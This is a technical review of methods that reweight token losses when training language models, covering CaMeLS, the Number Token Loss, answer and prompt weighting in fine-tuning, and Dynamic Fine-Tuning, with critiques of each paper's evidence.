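Hu, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learning Online Adaptation of Language Models*, trained a small model to choose how much each token counts in the loss when an old model is updated on recent articles. In their example, an article names Rishi Sunak as prime minister and begins its next sentence with "Reports". The old model may assign a fairly high probability to "Rishi", because he was already well known, but a low one to "Reports", because almost any word can begin a sentence. Standard training therefore adjusts the model more to predict "Reports" than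 to predict "Rishi", the word that carries the news.

Their method, CaMeLS, needs a set of documents with questions about them. The weighting model, with parameters $\phi$, reads a document x and gives each token a weight. A small question-answering model, with parameters $\theta$, then takes one training step on the weighted loss:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L}\big(\theta, x, w_\phi(x)\big)$$

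where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Next, the updated model answers a question q about the document without seeing it. The program adjusts $\phi$ to reduce

$$-\log p_{\theta'}(y \mid q) + 0.1\,D,$$

where y is the right answer and D measures how much the update changed the model's predictions on unrelated web text. In practice the small model reads six documents in a row before the program adjusts the weights. After this training, the weighting model can process new documents without any questions.

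Hu, Mitchell and colleagues tested the method on streams of 1,170 to 3,001 news and Wikipedia texts. It improved answers more than weighting tokens equally, training only on names and dates, or weighting by TF-IDF. The TF-IDF test came before the work of Li, Larson and Leach, who believed in 2026 that nobody had weighted token losses this way. The learned weights also worked on GPT-J, a model more than 70 times the size of the one used to learn them. The team tuned the learning rate separately for each method, which makes the comparison more convincing than most in this field.

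Some of the advantage over equal weights comes from preserving the model's ability to answer questions. Training with equal weights gradually made one model's answers worse, and what it had learned showed only after extra training on question answering. Even with that extra training, many of the models did not improve significantly with equal weights.

Numbers and proper nouns most often received high weights. However, giving every token the average weight for its part of speech either did worse than equal weights or brought no significant gain. Rounding the learned weights to two values reduced performance only slightly. A yes-or-no choice for each token therefore seems good enough if it depends on the context, but a rule that favours every name and number does not.

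*Memory-Efficient Gradient Unrolling for Large-Scale Bi-level Optimization* (2024) uses CaMeLS as a test problem for a method that takes less memory to train one model through another model's updates.

### A near miss and a distant one

Token weighting can't make the loss reflect how far a wrong number is from the true value, because a weight only multiplies the loss on the observed token. Suppose the true value is 50, each number is a single token, and the model gives "50" a probability of 0.1. Whether the other 0.9 is on "49" or "90", the cross-entropy is 2.30 nats, and a weight of 4 raises it to 9.21.

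The Number Token Loss, which Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Regress, Don’t Guess*, adds a term for distance:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y + \lambda \sum_j p_j\,|v_y - v_j|$$

Here $y$ is the correct token, $v_j$ is the numerical value of token $j$, the sum runs over all number tokens, and $\lambda$ is normally 0.3.

| Where the other 0.9 goes | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with weight 4 | Distance term before λ | Number Token Loss |
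|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 2.30 | 9.21 | 0.9 | 2.57 |
| 90 | 2.30 | 9.21 | 36 | 13.10 |

Another version of the loss squares the gap between the true value and the model's average prediction. Lukasik, Meng and colleagues (2025) developed the same idea independently in *Better autoregressive regression with LLMs via regression-aware fine-tuning*. The weakness of this loss is that errors can cancel. If the true value is 50, a model that splits its probability evenly between 10 and 90 has an average prediction of 50, so its loss is zero unless a cross-entropy term is included.

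The distance term can temporarily favour a wrong answer. If the correct answer is "50" and the model gives it a probability of 0.1, with 0.45 each for "49" and "90", cross-entropy pushes both wrong logits down by 0.45. With the distance term, the logit of "90" goes down by 3.4, but that of "49" goes up by 1.9, which is more than the 1.5 for "50". Getting close to the correct number first makes sense for a temperature, but not for a bus route or a telephone number. If the last digit of a telephone number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, the combined loss is lowest when the model gives 4 and 5 about 12.5% each and 0 and 9 about 7% each.

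Tokenisation causes a further problem. Zausinger and colleagues recommend splitting numbers into single digits, and their loss treats every digit position alike. If the correct number is 50, a prediction of 49 is off by 1 in the first digit and 9 in the second, a total of 10, while 90 is off by 4 in the first digit only. So 49 is penalised more than 90, even though it is closer to 50. (In training, the model sees the correct "5" before it predicts the second digit, so it might not actually predict a 9 there.) *Advancing Sequential Numerical Prediction in Autoregressive Models* (2025) addresses the problem by adding a loss on the whole number.

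In the main experiment, the Number Token Loss raised the accuracy of a 220-million-parameter T5 model from 64% to 75% on maths questions like those in training, and from 37% to 43% on harder ones. A 3-billion-parameter version improved from 13.5% to 17.7% on GSM8K. Scores on a reading test with few numbers did not change.

A smaller arithmetic experiment suggests that splitting numbers into digits accounts for some of the improvement. On harder questions, the new loss raised accuracy from 5% to 6% with the original tokeniser, and from 9% to 10% with the digit tokeniser. On easier questions, the digit tokeniser did slightly better without the new loss. If the plain T5 in the main experiment kept its original tokeniser, part of the gain there also comes from splitting numbers into digits. *Estimating Numbers without Regression* (2023) likewise found that a better way of tokenising numbers can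 match or nearly match changes to the model itself.

The Number Token Loss itself helped more when the goal was to get close to the right number. When T5 predicted how funny people would find a joke, the loss cut the typical error from 2.02 to 1.81, with the digit tokeniser used in both cases. *HouseholdBench* (2026), an independent test of how well models predict households' economic behaviour, also reports better numerical and probability predictions when fine-tuning includes this loss. Plain cross-entropy is still a valid way to train a model to output numbers digit by digit, as *Decoding-based Regression* (2025) shows.

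Newer losses, including those in *DEL* (2026) and *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026), still penalize a wrong number less when it is closer to the correct one. This is less clearly useful for remembered facts. A history that gives the wrong year for a siege needs a correction even if the year is close.

### Do any of these methods reduce hallucination?

A lower training loss does not guarantee better factual accuracy, so any claim about accuracy needs a direct test. *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (2023) compared two models with similar perplexity and found a significant gap in their factual accuracy. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), a small Llama model was trained on the same documents 100 times. Its perplexity fell and then levelled off, while its recall of facts peaked after three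 to five passes and then collapsed.

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 test raising the loss weight of factual tokens in general. The closest mostly reduce the influence of doubtful facts instead. *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) marks the factual parts of example responses and scores each sentence for the risk that it is poorly supported. On factual tokens in risky sentences, it adds a penalty proportional to $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the demonstrated token. The penalty discourages high confidence in that token and applies only where the token is the model's first choice and would remain so.

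The average over three factual tests rose from 74.0 to 74.5 for Qwen3-4B, from 73.0 to 75.7 for Qwen3-8B and from 71.5 to 72.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. Leaving the risky facts out of the loss gave 73.8 for Qwen3-4B, slightly below standard training. That model's half-point gain with the full method may be due to chance, since other penalty strengths gave scores from 73.7 to 74.1. The larger gain for Qwen3-8B is partly due to a weak baseline, which scored below the 4B model on PopQA, a set of questions about facts of varying popularity. Two rival methods produced most of the same gain. The question-answering tests supplied five retrieved passages with each question, so they mainly measure how well a model uses sources.

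*Do I Really Know?* (2026) applies selective loss to examples in which a model checks its own answer. A false first answer gets a loss weight of 0, so the model can learn to detect the error without being trained to produce it.

Two other experiments address the question less directly. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) repeated some training examples several times, which cut hallucination by about 40% but worsened calibration. The benefit depended on the type of model and when the repetition happened. Because repetition adds weight to whole examples, the result doesn't show what extra weight on a name or date would do. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) studied models that describe pictures. It found that extra weight on the tokens that help a model name objects made it name more objects that were in the picture, but also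 more that were not.

### Facts the model does not know

The result with pictures illustrates a general objection to weighting facts. Suppose a model has no information about a minor composer, and a training response gives her birthplace as Lyon. The model can lower its loss by storing that fact, or by learning to name a plausible French city whenever asked about an obscure French composer. Extra weight on "Lyon" reinforces both. It also makes the model more likely to name a city than to admit ignorance, if the words that begin an admission carry only the normal weight.

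There is good evidence that fine-tuning a model on new information can increase hallucination. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which such fine-tuning first lowered hallucination and later raised it. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) rewrote training responses to keep only claims the base model could consistently recall. Models trained on the rewritten responses made fewer factual errors and were better at declining questions they couldn't answer.

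Besides encouraging guessing, training on new facts can cause errors about facts the model already knew. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught a model that an invented city called Bergadena was in Greece, and it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. The mistakes did not appear when the invented place had a code for a name. The researchers attribute most of the damage to interference between similar facts, and they reduced it with self-distillation, which trains the model to stay close to its own earlier predictions. This let the model learn the new facts and keep the old ones.

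These experiments did not vary the weight on factual tokens, so they don't show how much a higher weight would add to the harm. The risk should be smaller in pretraining, where a fact may appear many times in different words, than in fine-tuning on a single mention. A model that has to learn this week's news can't do so if training leaves out everything it doesn't already know.

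## Does giving answer tokens more weight help in fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning data often has a fixed layout, so a program can find the important tokens by their position. A typical example contains a prompt, reasoning, and a final answer. Standard SFT gives prompt tokens a weight of 0 and all other tokens a weight of 1. Some developers raise the weight of the answer because it determines whether the response is correct, and others give the prompt some weight too.

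If a response has N tokens, of which k belong to the answer, and each answer token has weight w, the answer's share of the total weight is

$$\frac{wk}{wk+(N-k)}.$$

A 3-token answer in a 300-token response has 1% of the total loss weight in standard SFT. Giving each answer token a weight of 10 raises the answer's share to 30/327, or about 9%, and a weight of 99 would raise it to half.

These weights depend only on a token's role. Other methods estimate a token's importance from the model's predictions, but *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) warns that it is difficult to tell a hard reasoning step from noise by probability or loss alone.

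### A second stage for answers

The most drastic way to emphasise the answer is to leave everything else out of the loss. Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, do this in the second stage of their method, SFTKey. Before training, they divide each example response by hand into reasoning and answer, and put tags around each part. In the first stage, the model trains on the whole tagged response. In the second, it trains further on the same examples, but the loss covers only the tokens after the reasoning.

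The team fine-tuned five models on four datasets: GSM8K; OpenR1-Math, which has 220,000 maths problems; OpenBookQA, which has multiple-choice science questions; and CoT-Collection, a mixture of tasks with worked reasoning. A larger language model judged whether the final answers were right. The table shows average accuracy over the four tasks in percent. (The averages here come from the individual scores, because some of the paper's own averages don't match them.)

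| Model | Standard SFT | SFT with tags | Answers only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.9 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.2 | 67.0 | 71.8 | 73.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 57.6 | 55.6 | 62.8 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.7 | 57.2 | 62.7 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.6 | 54.4 | 55.6 | 55.4 |

The two-stage method beat standard SFT on every model, by an average of 4.9 points. Most of this gain came from OpenR1-Math, where accuracy rose by an average of 15 points, compared with only 1.4 points across the other three tasks. Qwen3-8B gained 29 points on OpenR1-Math but had no notable gain on the other tasks.

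It is hard to see why a little more training on final answers would help so much on one maths dataset and so little on another. The second stage adds training passes, and the standard SFT models did not get the same number of extra passes. The paper also doesn't explain how OpenR1-Math was split into training and test problems. If some problems were in both, more training on their answers would raise the score through memorisation. For the smallest model, three of the four methods have exactly the same score on GSM8K as on CoT-Collection, which looks like a copying error.

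Training on answers alone beat tagged SFT on four of the five models, and beat the two-stage method on the three smallest. But it made models worse at following the required format. Qwen2.5-7B never produced the required tags, SmolLM3-3B produced them in 7% of responses, and Qwen3-8B in 75%. This is expected because the loss skipped the start of every response, so the models were never trained to open with a reasoning tag. With the two-stage method, these three models followed the format in 91% to almost 100% of responses. The one clear drop was for SmolLM3-3B on OpenR1-Math, where the rate fell from 90% with tagged SFT to 65%.

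On GSM8K, SmolLM3-3B scored 83.5% after training on answers alone and 68.5% after training on whole tagged responses. Emphasis on the answer may have little to do with this gap. Perhaps the example solutions were worse than the reasoning the model would have written by itself, and leaving them out of the loss avoided some damage. Scores from before fine-tuning would help test this, but the paper doesn't include them.

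### Copying the result

Suppose the problem is to find how many rolls a bakery has left after making 12 trays of 15 and selling 38 rolls. The example solution contains the steps 12 × 15 = 180 and 180 − 38 = 142, then gives the answer as 142. During training, the model's context includes these correct steps when it predicts the answer, so it only has to copy the last number.

When someone uses the model, it reads its own working instead of the training example's. If it writes that 12 × 15 = 170, it will probably subtract correctly, get 132, and copy that. The error is in the multiplication, and extra weight on the correct answer, "142", doesn't fix it.

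A hypothetical example shows how little there is to gain from giving answer tokens more weight. If a solution has 20 steps, and the model gets each step right 98% of the time and copies the result into the final answer correctly 99.5% of the time, it answers 66.4% of problems correctly. Perfect copying would raise this to 66.8%. Getting each step right 99% of the time, with no change in copying, would raise it to 81.4%.

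The answer's share of the gradient is also smaller than its share of the weight. If the model gives each of three answer tokens a probability of 0.99 and each has a weight of 10, the gradients on the correct tokens' logits add up to 0.3 in magnitude. If the average for the 297 reasoning tokens is 0.2, their total is about 59. The answer then has 9% of the weight but about 0.5% of the gradient.

Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, tested several answer weights on GSM8K. Their method gives each role in the response a share of the total weight. If role c has $n_c$ tokens, its share is

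$$\frac{n_c^{\alpha}}{\sum_j n_j^{\alpha}}.$$

Setting α = 1 gives standard SFT, while α = 0 gives every role the same share of the weight, regardless of length. When α is below 0, the shortest role gets the largest share. The answer makes up 5.09% of the tokens in GSM8K solutions, and a delimiter in the data marks where it begins. The accuracies are averages over five runs with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which scored 58.2% before fine-tuning.

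| α | Answer's share of the weight | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard SFT) | 5% | 68.4% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 67.8% |
| 0 | 50% | 67.4% |
| −0.5 | 81% | 64.8% |

Splitting the weight equally between the answer and the reasoning made each answer token count almost 19 times as much as a reasoning token, but accuracy did not improve. With 81% of the weight on the answer, accuracy fell by 3.6 points. The most likely reason is that too little weight was left for learning the reasoning, though the model may also have begun its answers too early. The total weight is the same in every row, so the results don't simply reflect a change in the overall scale of the loss.

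This result comes from one small model and one set of short solutions, but it agrees with the SFTKey results on the same task. There, the two-stage method gained an average of 1.8 points over standard SFT, with no gain for the largest model. Extra weight on answer tokens might still help a model that reasons well but reports its conclusions badly, for instance by picking the wrong letter in a multiple-choice test.

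### Answers that stand alone

The objection doesn't apply if nothing before the answer reveals it. When a response opens with "No" and then explains why, the model has to predict "No" from the question alone. With equal weighting, that token gets 0.3% of the weight in a 300-token response.

In their main experiment, Heimann and Jacob fine-tuned models on 1,176 facts about housing law, each with a yes-or-no answer, a citation and some standard prose. The same question can have different answers in different jurisdictions, so the models have to learn each answer. In standard SFT, the citations get 81% of the weight and the answers about 5%.

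The answer score below is the chance that the model gives "yes" a higher probability for a jurisdiction where the answer is yes than for one where it is no, so guessing would score 0.5. The citation score is how often the model ranks the right citation above nine other real ones.

| Training | Qwen3.5-9B, answers | Qwen3.5-9B, citations | Llama 3.1-8B, answers | Llama 3.1-8B, citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
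| None | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Standard SFT | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Equal share for each role | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Answers only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

Giving the answer and the rest of the response equal shares of the weight roughly doubles the improvement in answers over the untrained model, and barely worsens the citations. Training on answers alone improves the answers about as much, but it leaves the models worse at citations than they were before fine-tuning. So there seems to be little reason to drop the rest of the response when it can keep half or more of the weight without doing harm.

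Heimann and Jacob also included a type of control that most work on token weighting lacks. They kept the rule of equal shares but assigned tokens to groups at random, using spans of similar lengths to the real ones. One random grouping recovered 9% of the improvement over standard SFT, and another did slightly worse than standard SFT. When a language model labelled the roles, the method recovered 85%. The gain therefore depends on putting the weight on the answer, not just on making the weights uneven. They also report that their findings hold at other learning rates.

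Most of the gain was in specific facts. On questions outside the training data, equal shares raised Qwen's answer score only slightly, from 0.58 with standard SFT to 0.60. The scores measure which answer a model ranks higher rather than what it writes. Free writing improved too, but Heimann and Jacob acknowledge that it could still be much better.

### Groups without labelled roles

Most fine-tuning data doesn't mark its important tokens so clearly. Kim, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *SFT-GO*, use a program to sort the tokens of each example into an important and an unimportant group, then put extra weight on whichever group the model currently predicts worse. The loss is

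$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{all}} + \lambda\,\max\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{important}},\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{unimportant}}\right),$$

where each term on the right is an average cross-entropy, and λ is 0.9 at the start of training.

They tried three ways of sorting the tokens: TF-IDF scores, excess loss (as in RHO-1), and LLMLingua-2, a model that shortens prompts by predicting which tokens a reader could do without. They fine-tuned Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on LIMA, a set of about 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and on Alpaca, which has about 52,000 synthetic ones.

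All three versions beat standard SFT in all four comparisons when scores were averaged over eight benchmarks and five runs. LLMLingua-2 did best overall, with gains of 0.9 to 2.2 points. But MMLU scores hardly changed, and when the smaller model was trained on Alpaca, about 90% of its gain came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

It is doubtful that these gains come from emphasis on important tokens. With TF-IDF, the loss on the important group soon fell below the loss on the unimportant group, so the extra weight moved to the unimportant tokens. If 30% of the tokens count as important and λ = 0.9, each important token then has a weight of 0.1 and each unimportant one a weight of about 1.4. (Kim and colleagues reduced λ over time when training on Alpaca, which would narrow this gap.) TF-IDF still improved the averages, and on LIMA it did nearly as well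 as LLMLingua-2. A comparison with random groups would help show what caused the gains.

Giving extra weight to whichever group of tokens the model predicts worse is also a strange rule for responses with reasoning. If the answer is easy to predict once the model has read the reasoning, the reasoning will get the extra weight. That might be right for arithmetic, since the reasoning is where the errors occur, but it is the opposite of answer weighting.

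Heimann and Jacob tested SFT-GO on their housing questions. With its TF-IDF groups, it scored below standard SFT (0.63 against 0.65 for Qwen, and 0.53 against 0.63 for Llama). With groups based on the tokens' real roles, the scores rose to 0.76 and 0.77, about the same as with equal shares. Identifying the answer tokens therefore seems to matter more than the exact rule for weighting them. But on another dataset, used to teach Qwen legal facts it had consistently got wrong, SFT-GO did worse than standard SFT even with the right groups.

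### Should the prompt count?

Fine-tuning conventionally leaves the prompt out of the loss. One argument for this is that a model that answers questions doesn't need to write them. But prompts are extra text to learn from, and predicting them may keep the model from overfitting when responses are short. Giving prompt tokens a fixed weight doesn't change the best predictions for the response, but it reduces the response's share of the loss. The case for including prompts in the loss is strongest when responses are short compared with prompts, or when there are few examples.

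Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, ran the largest comparison. They set the prompt weight and the response weight separately to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, which gives 35 settings, excluding the one where both are 0. They trained five models on three datasets with every setting, for 525 runs, and averaged the scores on five benchmarks. Standard SFT was not the best setting for any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and the best setting beat it by a relative 6.55% on average.

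This is much weaker evidence than it sounds. If all 35 settings were equally good, any particular one would have about a 65% chance of never winning in 15 attempts. The team also picked the best of the 35 settings on the same benchmarks they used to measure its 6.55% lead. In nine of the 15 combinations, the relative gain was below 5%.

The results for individual benchmarks even give some support to leaving the prompt out. A prompt weight of 0 was best in 32 of the 75 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark (43%), although only five of the 35 settings tested (14%) used it. Chatterjee and colleagues emphasise the other 43 combinations and conclude that ignoring the prompt is suboptimal. For Mistral-7B trained on Tülu-v2, the largest dataset, the best prompt weight was 0. The reported one-point gain therefore came from multiplying the standard loss by a constant, so it was due to either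 a change in learning rate or luck.

Some of the other differences look too large to be chance. On Alpaca-Cleaned, Mistral-7B's score rose from 53.2 to 64.0 with a prompt weight of 0.6 and a response weight of 0.4. Repeated runs would show how much of this gain is reliable. The best prompt weight averaged about 0.35 on the datasets with 1,000 and 52,000 examples and 0.20 on the one with 150,000, which fits the idea that training on prompts helps more when data is scarce. Chatterjee and colleagues also found that the best prompt weight tended to be higher when responses were long relative to prompts, which contradicts earlier work. But they had only three datasets, and their correlation of 0.5 is the weakest positive rank correlation possible with three points.

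*Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) made a smaller comparison, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30,000 synthetic examples. The average score was 39.4 with the prompt in the loss and 38.7 without it. Without English and French, the gap was wider, with averages of 31.8 and 29.7. Data is scarce in many of the remaining languages, so the prompts may be useful as additional text.

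In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave prompt tokens the same weight as answer tokens, except for template markers. For Llama-2-7B, tuned on seven datasets of about 1,000 to 13,500 examples, this raised the average score over 18 standard tasks by 0.5 to 2.5 points. On two datasets with long prompts and short outputs, the win rate against an older model, as scored by a judge model, rose from about 5% to 10%, but it did not change on the LIMA dataset. When prompts were kept 10 times as long as outputs, the benefit was greatest with few training examples.

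They attribute the improvement to less overfitting. Training with the prompt in the loss gave a higher loss on the training data but a lower one on new data, and the models' outputs resembled the training examples less. The benchmark scores fit this explanation. Standard SFT lowered the model's average score on the 18 standard tasks for all seven datasets. Including the prompt in the loss still lowered it for six, but usually by less, so much of the benefit came from the model losing less of its original ability.

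Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tested ten prompt weights from 0 to 1 on two 7-billion-parameter Llama models. The prompt weight had no significant effect on two of their datasets, where responses were on average 3.3 and 7.8 times as long as prompts. On a third, where responses averaged 15 tokens and prompts about 180, a fitted curve put the best prompt weight at 0.24. At that setting, the response would still have only about a quarter of the total weight, compared with 8% if prompts counted fully.

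The best prompt weight for training data with short responses also depended on the test. Small weights mostly worked best on multiple-choice and short-answer tests, but the gains were below two points. On tests of long responses, a weight near 1 worked best and raised scores by about 20 points. Much of that gain probably comes from how Huerta-Enochian and Ko built the dataset. They reversed examples with long responses, so that the old response became part of the prompt and the model had to work out the original request. Training on those prompts therefore meant training on good long responses, which wouldn't be the case if the prompts were ordinary user questions.

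## Should tokens the model finds unlikely count for less in fine-tuning?

A pretrained model already predicts most tokens in a typical fine-tuning dataset well. A token to which it assigns a low probability may be new knowledge or just noise. Focal loss gives relatively more weight to such tokens. Several recent fine-tuning methods give them less, and their reported gains in mathematics are much larger than those of focal-style losses on text. Some of the gain may come from how researchers test the models.

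### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, introduced the simplest of these methods, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT). It multiplies each token's loss by the probability that the model currently gives to that token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DFT}} = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t$$

The symbol sg stands for "stop-gradient", which means the training program treats the weight as a constant. The method takes one extra line of code and needs no second model.

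In the siege example, the model gives "1453" a probability of 0.05. Standard SFT pushes its logit up by 0.95, and DFT pushes it up by 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. The comma has the same probability, so DFT pushes its logit up by the same small amount.

The derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p, so when DFT multiplies it by p, just the derivative of p is left. DFT therefore maximises the sum of the probabilities of the demonstrated tokens, while SFT maximises the sum of their logarithms. Raising a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 improves the SFT objective by 2.3 and the DFT objective by only 0.009. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 improves the SFT objective by 0.59 and the DFT objective by 0.40.

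### The argument from reinforcement learning

Wu and colleagues arrived at this weight by comparing SFT with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses, a reward function scores them, and the policy gradient raises the log-probability of each response in proportion to its reward. The SFT gradient has an equivalent in that form. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives to a complete response y after the prompt x, and let y* be the demonstration. Then

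$$\nabla \log \pi(y^*\mid x) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right].$$

On the right-hand side, the model samples a response and earns a reward of 1 if it matches the demonstration exactly, and 0 otherwise. The formula divides this reward by the response's probability. Wu and colleagues blame this division for the limits of SFT. It gives an unlikely demonstration a very large weight, which they believe makes training unstable and encourages overfitting. Multiplying by π cancels the division.

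The identity is correct, but it doesn't show that dividing by the response's probability is a defect. A response with a probability of one in a million gets a weight of a million, but the model would write it only once in a million samples, so the two effects cancel. SFT never samples from the model, so the huge weight never appears in training. Under the standard loss, the gradient on an observed token's logit has magnitude 1 − p, which can't exceed 1. *GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same identity, and its warning of "gradient explosion" has the same problem. The argument is also too broad, since it would count against cross-entropy in any classifier.

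In the identity, an equally good solution worded differently from the demonstration also gets no reward, and DFT doesn't change that.

Another gap is that the derivation, taken literally, weights a whole response by its probability rather than weighting each token separately. If a response has 300 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.7, that weight is about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁷. To keep the numbers stable, Wu and colleagues gave each token its own weight instead, as PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, also does.

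They later tested the alternatives on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model that averaged 15.9% on their benchmarks before training. Weighting each response by its overall probability gave 15.8%, weighting it by the geometric mean of its token probabilities gave 17.2%, and weighting each token by its own probability gave 31.6%. The first method follows from the derivation but had almost no effect, so the gain from token weights needs another explanation. Wu and colleagues suggest that tokens that are hard to predict are often noise, so a model may do better if it doesn't imitate them.

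### Results in mathematics

In the main experiment, they fine-tuned five models on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of problems ranging from school exercises to international olympiads. They tested each model on five benchmarks, drawing 16 responses to each problem at a temperature of 1.0 and averaging the accuracy. A temperature of 1.0 means the model picks each token at random according to its own probabilities.

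| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

DFT did better than SFT with every model. For the two Qwen models, SFT barely helped on average and lowered scores on some of the harder tests. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the smaller Qwen model scored 15.9% before fine-tuning, 12.6% after SFT and 27.1% after DFT.

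The result is easy to reproduce in similar conditions. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap on the larger Qwen model in the rescaling experiment described earlier. The gap also remained when they used LoRA, with the smaller Qwen model scoring 16.9% with SFT and 32.9% with DFT. After three passes over about 45,000 cleaner solutions, the smaller model reached 29.2% with SFT and 38.2% with DFT. The better data and longer training helped SFT more than DFT, cutting the gap from 13.6 points to 9.0.

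Outside mathematics, the gains were smaller but mostly remained. After training on 10,000 general responses, three Qwen models scored between 2.6 and 4.7 points higher with DFT than with SFT on programming problems in eight languages. A model that reads diagrams scored 1.9 points higher with DFT than with SFT on MathVerse, a test of visual mathematics.

Factual recall was the exception. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia, SFT raised the score from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Wu and colleagues conclude that SFT is the safer choice for teaching new facts, because DFT tends to reinforce what the model already predicts. If the correct year has a probability of 0.001, its gradient under DFT is about a thousandth of its gradient under SFT.

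### A family of losses

DFT and cross-entropy are two members of a family that Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, studied in several domains:

$$f_\alpha(p) = \frac{1-p^{\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

As α approaches 0, this becomes −log p. At α = 1 it is 1 − p, which has the same gradient as DFT. The push on the observed token's logit has magnitude

$$p^{\alpha}(1-p).$$

| Probability of the observed token | Cross-entropy | α = 1 (DFT) | α = 10 |
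|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | about 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0005 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.035 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

DFT has the strongest effect on tokens with a probability of 0.5, and about the same effect on tokens at 0.01 as at 0.99. With α = 10, the peak moves up to about 0.91. Losses with a high α therefore mainly reinforce tokens that the model already assigns a high probability.

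Li and colleagues thought the best α would depend on the pretrained prior. They roughly measured the prior's strength by the average probability the model gave to the training tokens before fine-tuning. This average was about 0.8 for mathematical solutions and between 0.5 and 0.6 for medical reasoning. For the puzzles, which require reading a word drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters, it was 0.01 for three of the four models and 0.07 for the fourth.

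The table gives average accuracy for some of their models. The puzzle scores count only exact answers.

| Domain and model | Before training | Cross-entropy | α = 1 (DFT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.6 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Puzzles, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |
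| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 35.2 | 0 |

LLaMA-3.1-8B appears in all three domains, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain the pattern. In medicine, cross-entropy was better by 1.3 and 1.7 points with the two LLaMA models, and the two losses performed almost equally with the Qwen models.

DFT made the model worse at the puzzles. On a score that gives partial credit for answers similar to the right one, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 45 to 82 with cross-entropy but fell to 10 with DFT. The AdamW optimiser scales small gradients back up, so tiny weights can still produce large updates. DFT probably moved the model a long way towards the few tokens it could already predict and taught it nothing about the letters.

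The average probability of the training tokens after fine-tuning supports this. DFT directly maximises this average, so the higher value it reached in mathematics isn't independent evidence of success. On the puzzles, however, cross-entropy raised the average further than DFT did, because DFT's gradient is almost zero where the model gives the correct token a very low probability.

Li and colleagues also varied α. In mathematics, accuracy rose until α reached about 1 and then stayed level up to 10. On the puzzles, the smallest value they tried, 0.1, worked best, and results worsened quickly as α approached 1.

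As on the puzzles, cross-entropy did better than DFT in seven languages with little training data, including Yoruba, Nepali and Zulu. LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 7.1% on a test in those languages before instruction tuning on 95,000 examples. After tuning, it averaged 16.1% with cross-entropy and 11.5% with DFT. On four programming tests, however, a code model did better with DFT, averaging 77.8% compared with 74.7% for cross-entropy.

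### Leaving out the least likely tokens

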